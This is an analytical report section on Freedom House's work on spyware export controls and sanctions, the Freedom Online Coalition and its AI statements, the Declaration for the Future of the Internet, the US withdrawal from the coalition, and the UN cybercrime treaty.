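Officials need evidence before they can list or sanction a company, and much of it comes from outside government. In its submission on export controls, Freedom House argued for a regular channel between civil society and the officials who run the controls. It said the State and Treasury Departments already had one for human rights sanctions and that both sides had found it useful. By October 2024, Freedom House was crediting the Bureau of Industry and Security with starting regular consultations with civil society, though its submission may not have been the reason.

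Freedom House then tried to make the evidence easier to use. Its *Policy Alert March 20, 2025* (2025) announced a template that groups anywhere can fill in when they find a technology being used to violate human rights. The template sets out what the Commerce, State and Treasury Departments need to act. This could help a local group that has found spyware on an activist's phone but does not know that one department can restrict a company's supplies and another can freeze its assets. The template came out sixteen days after the State Department ended its grant for *Freedom on the Net*.

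In December 2025 Freedom House released a version of its template for the British government, which has its own sanctions powers. It pointed out that the Pall Mall code specifically notes the importance of sanctions against misuse. Freedom House says on the British form's page that civil society reporting largely made earlier government actions possible. The NSO case generally supports this, although Citizen Lab, Amnesty and others did the technical work there. No available record shows a listing or sanction that began with Freedom House's template.

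### US policy since 2024

A company can get off the Commerce Department's Entity List by changing its business. In February 2024, the department listed Sandvine, a Canadian networking company, for supplying technology that Egypt used for mass web monitoring and censorship. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company promised to leave dozens of undemocratic countries. The prospect of removal gives firms a reason to reform, provided officials check whether they have kept their promises.

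The second Trump administration has eased some of the pressure on spyware vendors. In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, whose Graphite spyware was involved in the Italian case. The Biden administration paused the contract within weeks to review whether it complied with the 2023 order, and ICE lifted the pause in August 2025. Reviving the contract did not necessarily breach the order, which was still in force but does not ban all commercial spyware. It shows how much the order depends on the officials who apply it, a weakness that the permanent law Freedom House requested would only partly fix.

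In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people connected to Intellexa, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the business. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, remained under sanctions. NSO, which American investors took over in 2025, was still on the Entity List at the start of 2026 and was trying to get off it. There is no confirmed change to its listing since then, and no confirmed law making the 2023 order permanent.

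Freedom House's recent advice on controlling sales of surveillance technology has been less specific. In 2025 it wrote that governments should use spyware only where it is legal, necessary and proportionate, but it asked for no export controls. The 2026 recommendations call for "accountability mechanisms and normative frameworks to disincentivize the misuse of surveillance tools", according to *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). Sanctions and listings would fit that description, but so would voluntary codes. The recommendations that Jennifer Brody presented at the launch, as summarized in *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026), also omit export controls. The only specific tool that Freedom House still promotes to US officials is the template, which it featured on its policy page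 in December 2026.

### AI chips

The US controls on advanced AI chips have a different purpose, which is mainly to slow China's progress in military technology and advanced AI. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance levels. Whether a sale needs a license depends chiefly on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese police force could both need a license for the same chip, even though only the police force is likely to use it for surveillance.

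In 2022, Freedom House asked democracies to strictly limit sales of surveillance technology and of "general-purpose products" whose computing power or AI capabilities could enhance it. Read literally, this could cover advanced chips, but the text does not mention them or set any limit on performance. Freedom House has no confirmed position on chip controls, and the 2022 request is the closest it has come to one. Its 2023 and 2024 recommendations left out general-purpose products and asked only for limits on surveillance technology itself.

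## Agreements among governments on internet freedom and AI

The Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) is meant to coordinate its member governments' diplomacy on human rights online. Its purpose is wider than that of the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative or the 2023 statement on spyware, which each deal with one problem. Freedom House has advised and criticized the coalition, and coalition members have cited Freedom House's research at the United Nations.

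Governments founded the Freedom Online Coalition in The Hague in December 2011. At first they focused on censorship, network shutdowns and surveillance, according to *An introduction to the Freedom Online Coalition* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank. They later took up cybersecurity and unequal access to the internet. By mid-2026 the coalition had 41 members, including Canada, Japan, Ghana and Mongolia.

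### How the coalition works

A government that wants to join the Freedom Online Coalition sends a letter, and the coalition's secretariat reports on the government's human rights record. If a steering committee of members recommends the applicant, the whole membership decides by a "silence procedure", in which the proposal passes unless a member objects in writing, usually within fifteen days. If a member objects, the committee can hold a secret vote, in which approval requires a two-thirds majority.

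One government chairs the coalition for a year and can serve a second. The United States chaired it in 2023, followed by the Netherlands, Estonia and, in 2026, Switzerland. The chair decides which statements to develop and assigns a member to write each one.

A draft statement goes through the same silence procedure. If no member objects, the coalition issues it in the name of all members. If one does, the drafter can issue it in the names of only the members that opt in. This stops one government from blocking the rest, but a statement with the coalition's name on it may have the support of little more than half the members.

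The FOC Advisory Network, about 30 people from civil society, business and academia, advises the governments. It can comment on drafts or offer unsolicited advice, but the governments don't have to act on either.

Allie Funk of Freedom House joined the Freedom Online Coalition's Advisory Network in March 2022, according to *FOC Admits New Members to Its 2022-2024 Advisory Network Cohort* by Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group whose director is also a member of the network. The coalition's *Advisory Network* page also lists Funk for the 2024–2026 term. Media Rights Agenda names 29 of the 30 members for 2026–2028, and none is from Freedom House. Freedom House's confirmed service therefore lasted about four years. There is no public explanation for why it ended.

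### Freedom House's criticisms, and what happened next

Funk was a main author of the 2023 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, so its criticisms of the coalition came partly from inside it. Freedom House wanted the coalition to become better known, speak up more, publicly and privately, about threats to rights, and do more in bodies such as the Group of Seven. It also wanted a way to evaluate whether members followed the coalition's principles, and a larger, more diverse advisory network.

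The Freedom Online Coalition has become more attractive to governments. Blinken (2024) said in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Freedom Online Coalition Ministerial Event* that it had grown from 32 to 41 members in four years. Global Affairs Canada (2024) put membership at 42 by that December in *Freedom Online Coalition issues joint statement*. No survey has measured how many people outside diplomacy have heard of the coalition.

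It has also kept issuing statements, but its rules let members single out a country only in exceptional cases, after repeated and publicly documented violations. At the UN Human Rights Council in March 2025, for example, members condemned internet shutdowns without naming any government that had imposed one. Outsiders cannot judge how much pressure members apply in private.

Of Freedom House's complaints about the coalition, the one about members' own conduct remains the most valid. Outside of reviews, members report on themselves. Only the chair or the steering committee can start a review, and everything except an expulsion stays confidential. A review can still end in expulsion, and the member under review has no say in the final decision.

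Kenya and Georgia show how little this restrains member governments. During protests over taxes in June 2024, Kenya cut internet connections for about seven hours and arrested hundreds of people. It had the largest decline in internet freedom of the 72 countries in Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025). Georgia signed the March 2025 statement, which expressed concern about governments that criminalize speech. The next year it lost its Free rating because, as Vesteinsson reported, the authorities kept suppressing online activism and criticism of the ruling party. Both countries were still members in mid-2026. One reason to keep them is that a government that leaves no longer has to listen to its partners' objections at meetings. But if there was a confidential review, Kenyans and Georgians would not have learned from it whether anyone had objected.

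The Freedom Online Coalition's advisory network started with 30 members, according to the coalition's *Membership of FOC Advisory Network Announced*, and has 30 now. About 20 of the 29 people named in 2026 were new, but the mix of regions and sectors changed less. Four members are based in Africa, but the previous network already included people from three African organizations. Large technology companies are still well represented.

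Freedom House has not said whether it is satisfied. Its 2025 recommendations do not mention the coalition.

### Four statements on AI

The coalition's statements on AI have become broader over time, while the number of governments known to support them has fallen.

| Statement | Confirmed support | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | All 32 members | Repressive uses of AI, especially facial recognition and automated content moderation |
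| September 2024 | Issued as a coalition statement; individual signatories unconfirmed | How governments should buy and use AI |
| June 2025 | 24 of 42 members, plus Taiwan as an observer | Risks to rights from AI in general, including disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage |
| July 2026 | Current and former Advisory Network members; individual governments unconfirmed | The UN's new dialogue on AI governance |

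The Freedom Online Coalition's 2020 *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* objected to facial recognition mainly when states used it unlawfully or for "repressive and authoritarian purposes". A democracy could sign the statement without changing how its own police used the technology. The moratorium letter that Freedom House signed a few months later was much stricter, because it applied to US agencies.

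Blinken, who announced the 2024 statement, described it as guidance for governments on buying and using AI in ways that protect rights, safety and privacy, and he urged members to put it into practice quickly.

In the Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), the signatories called on governments and companies not to develop, deploy or export AI systems that can "predictably be used to undermine human rights". They also asked developers to check for risks to rights throughout a system's life, consult the people it affects, and show that they could switch it off if it caused unforeseen harm. But many of the requests are soft. For example, governments should "explore" shared reporting of AI misuse and require companies to check for risks only "where appropriate".

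Several of these ideas, such as human oversight, independent evaluation and a way to seek redress, resemble what Freedom House requested in 2023. That is weak evidence of influence, because many other groups were asking for the same things. Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law presented the statement at a session recorded in the IGF's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). He co-led the coalition's AI task force with the Dutch and German governments. If an adviser shaped the text, it was more likely Lampell than Funk.

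The United States did not sign in 2025, although it was one of the 32 members that backed the 2020 statement, during President Trump's first term. Australia, Italy, Japan, South Korea and all four African members also did not sign. They gave no public reasons, and some may have run out of time to get approval at home.

The 2026 statement concerned the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others discuss cooperation on AI. The forum first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU's delegate called it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject. In its statement, the coalition asked governments not to use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or the targeting of journalists.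 It also discussed at length poorer countries' lack of computing infrastructure and expertise, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* adds that the coalition favored human rights impact assessments and wanted the Dialogue to connect existing UN processes instead of duplicating them.

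Both current advisers and members of the 2024–2026 network endorsed the text. It is not confirmed that Funk was among them or that Freedom House itself took a position on the Dialogue.

### What a citation proves

On March 14, 2025, Estonia delivered a statement to the Human Rights Council on behalf of members of the Freedom Online Coalition, according to *HRC58* (2025) from Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. In the coalition's *Joint Statement Presented at the 58th Session* (2025), 33 of its 42 members cited *Freedom on the Net* as finding that global internet freedom had declined for the fourteenth year in a row. The next lines, about people arrested for nonviolent posts and sometimes imprisoned for more than ten years, also seem to draw on the report. The State Department had ended its grant for the report ten days before the statement was delivered, and the United States did not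 sign the statement.

This citation is the clearest sign of Freedom House's influence on a joint position of governments. It shows that diplomats knew the report and trusted it enough to rely on it in front of other states, but not that it changed their minds. The coalition had already issued a statement against election shutdowns in 2023, so the signatories were citing evidence for a view they already held. Stronger proof would be a draft that changed because of the report, or an official who credited it with a decision. The Dutch signature is slightly weaker evidence than the others because the Dutch foreign ministry helped fund the 2025 edition.

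The coalition's membership rules may also give Freedom House influence, because they list its reports among the sources for judging an applicant's record. A poor score could therefore count against a government that wants to join. But the reports are only examples of what the secretariat may use, and no known application has depended on one.

### The Declaration for the Future of the Internet

The Declaration for the Future of the Internet is a nonbinding statement of principles that the United States and about 60 partners launched on April 28, 2022. They promised to respect human rights online, protect privacy and make internet access more affordable (Council of the European Union, *Declaration for the Future of the Internet*, 2022). They also promised not to shut down the internet, block lawful content or misuse algorithms for unlawful surveillance, including "social score cards" for controlling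 their own populations. They said they would protect the system in which engineers, companies and civil society help governments run the internet.

The partners created no secretariat, reporting duty or complaints procedure to enforce the declaration. Marañon (2022), in *Joint Declaration for the "Future of the Internet"*, quoted a description of it as a "political commitment", and a partner that breaks such a commitment risks only embarrassment. Kenya, one of the original partners, had promised to avoid internet shutdowns like the one it imposed in 2024.

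The United States also had trouble meeting the Declaration's commitments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center welcomed the White House's commitment on the day of the launch but wrote in *White House Announces “Declaration for the Future of the Internet”* (2022) that the country had "a long way to go". It wanted surveillance reform, a comprehensive privacy law and an independent data protection agency, none of which Congress has since delivered. The partners had also promised to promote "data free flows with trust", but eighteen months later the US Trade Representative withdrew its proposals on data flows at the WTO. The withdrawal did not clearly break the promise, because the Declaration leaves each partner free to regulate at home.

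There is no confirmed Freedom House statement on the Declaration's launch, and no evidence that the organization helped write the text. In 2023, Freedom House's advice to democracies on internet diplomacy focused on the coalition. It also argued then that leaders in less free countries often justify repression by pointing to what democracies do, which fits the Declaration well. Its 2025 recommendations endorse a different text, the Global Declaration on Information Integrity Online.

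In March 2023, Wendy Sherman, then deputy secretary of state, was still presenting the Declaration as part of US policy (DFRLab, *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities*). No formal US withdrawal has been confirmed. But the Declaration depended largely on the interest of the governments that promoted it, and the United States, the most important of them, has since turned away from this kind of diplomacy.

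### The United States leaves the coalition

On January 7, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition. According to the coalition, the United States sent formal notice of its withdrawal to Switzerland, the chair, on February 10. The coalition's rules require only a letter to withdraw. The coalition said it regretted the decision and would remain open to working with the United States again.

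The administration gave reasons for leaving the 66 bodies as a group, but no reason specific to the coalition is confirmed. Media Rights Agenda's *United States Formally Withdraws from Freedom Online Coalition* reports that the memorandum followed an "America First" review, which found the bodies contrary to US interests. The State Department called them "wasteful, ineffective, or harmful", according to Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software. The administration may have objected to the coalition's commitment to "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", which appears throughout the coalition's rules and which the administration had told federal agencies to abandon. It may also have objected to the coalition's work against disinformation, since it regards much work of that kind as censorship.

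The administration's doubts about effectiveness have some basis, since the coalition does not bind its members and has never publicly disciplined one. *Trump Ends America's Leadership on Internet Freedom* (Komaitis, 2026) gave the best answer to them. Komaitis, who sat on the Advisory Network, expected the coalition to survive and thought it might even gain from being less exposed to American politics. But he argued that governments took its statements seriously partly because the United States, with its power over trade and security, stood behind them. Without the United States, China would find it easier to promote its model of state control over the internet.

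Komaitis cited the coalition's statement on Iran's internet blackout during the 2022 protests as an example of what the coalition could do. He credited the statement with helping to push technology companies to provide ways around the blackout. Its effect is hard to judge because the US Treasury had already loosened its sanctions that September so that companies could offer Iranians more of these services.

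In TechRadar's *Americans should be concerned*, the president of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the withdrawals "an abdication" of US commitments. Criticism also came from the Bush Center, the policy institute of the Republican former president George W. Bush, whose *Global Internet Freedom Needs a Champion* asked the government to reconsider the withdrawals and resume the State Department's internet freedom grants.

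No Freedom House statement on the withdrawal has been confirmed. Vesteinsson's essay for the 2026 edition does not mention it. The edition has a separate note on the United States, but that note covers conditions inside the country, which may explain the omission. Caution about criticizing Washington is probably not the reason, since the same note criticizes federal agencies for monitoring online activists and prosecuting journalists.

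### The fight over the UN cybercrime treaty

Freedom House has been much more outspoken about the UN Convention against Cybercrime. In January 2024, before the UN's planned final round of talks, it and 19 other groups submitted a joint statement to the negotiators. More than 100 groups backed the statement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Draft Cybercrime Treaty Threatens Rights* (2024). The groups wanted a treaty limited to cybercrime, with strong safeguards for human rights, and said governments should reject the draft if they could not agree on these minimum requirements (EFF, 2024).

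The Freedom Online Coalition's governments shared some of these worries. In July 2024, they warned in their *Joint Statement on the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* that states could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad. Negotiators approved a text on August 8 anyway. The Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network, whose members included Funk, then urged the coalition's governments to call a vote in the General Assembly and vote against the treaty.

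The advisers objected mainly to the treaty's rules on sharing electronic evidence, which cover any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that sets a five-year sentence for insulting the president could therefore ask another member of the treaty for an exile's messages as evidence. The other government may refuse if it believes the case is political, but it does not have to, and two authoritarian governments would have little reason to refuse each other.

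The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024 without a vote. In the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025), the governments acknowledged their advisers' concerns but supported adoption. They argued that criminals operate across borders and that police need a common way to get evidence from abroad. They pointed to safeguards in the text, such as independent review of police powers and the right to an effective remedy. The treaty also forbids members to interpret it as permitting the suppression of human rights. The governments promised to monitor how others applied the treaty and to demand accountability from any that abused it.

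The disagreement is largely about whether those safeguards will work where people need them most. The advisers pointed out that most of the safeguards depend on each country's own law, and that the treaty provides no realistic way to hold a government to account. Requiring a judge's approval, for example, offers little protection if the judge takes orders from the president. The supporters' best reply is that repressive governments already share data about dissidents without a treaty, and that this one at least gives critics a standard to cite. The advisers thought the treaty would do more to make such cooperation look legitimate than to help critics, especially if democracies joined.

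On October 6, 2025, shortly before the signing ceremony in Hanoi, Freedom House (2025), writing in its own name, asked UN members not to sign the convention. It warned that governments could use the convention to pursue exiled dissidents and get personal data from foreign companies. Its claim that the convention defines cybercrime to include "virtually any offense" committed with information technology was overstated, because the convention requires states to outlaw about a dozen specific acts, such as hacking and online fraud. The broad provisions that worried the advisers are the rules on investigation and evidence.

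Other groups repeated the appeal on the eve of the ceremony in epicenter.works' *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). More than 60 governments signed in Hanoi, including coalition members Britain, France and Australia, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect only after 40 ratifications, so governments that signed can still decide not to join. Freedom House also asked governments to develop other ways to cooperate against cybercrime and to refuse data requests that could lead to human rights violations. Even a government that ratifies the treaty could refuse many such requests, because the treaty lets it turn down those it believes are political.
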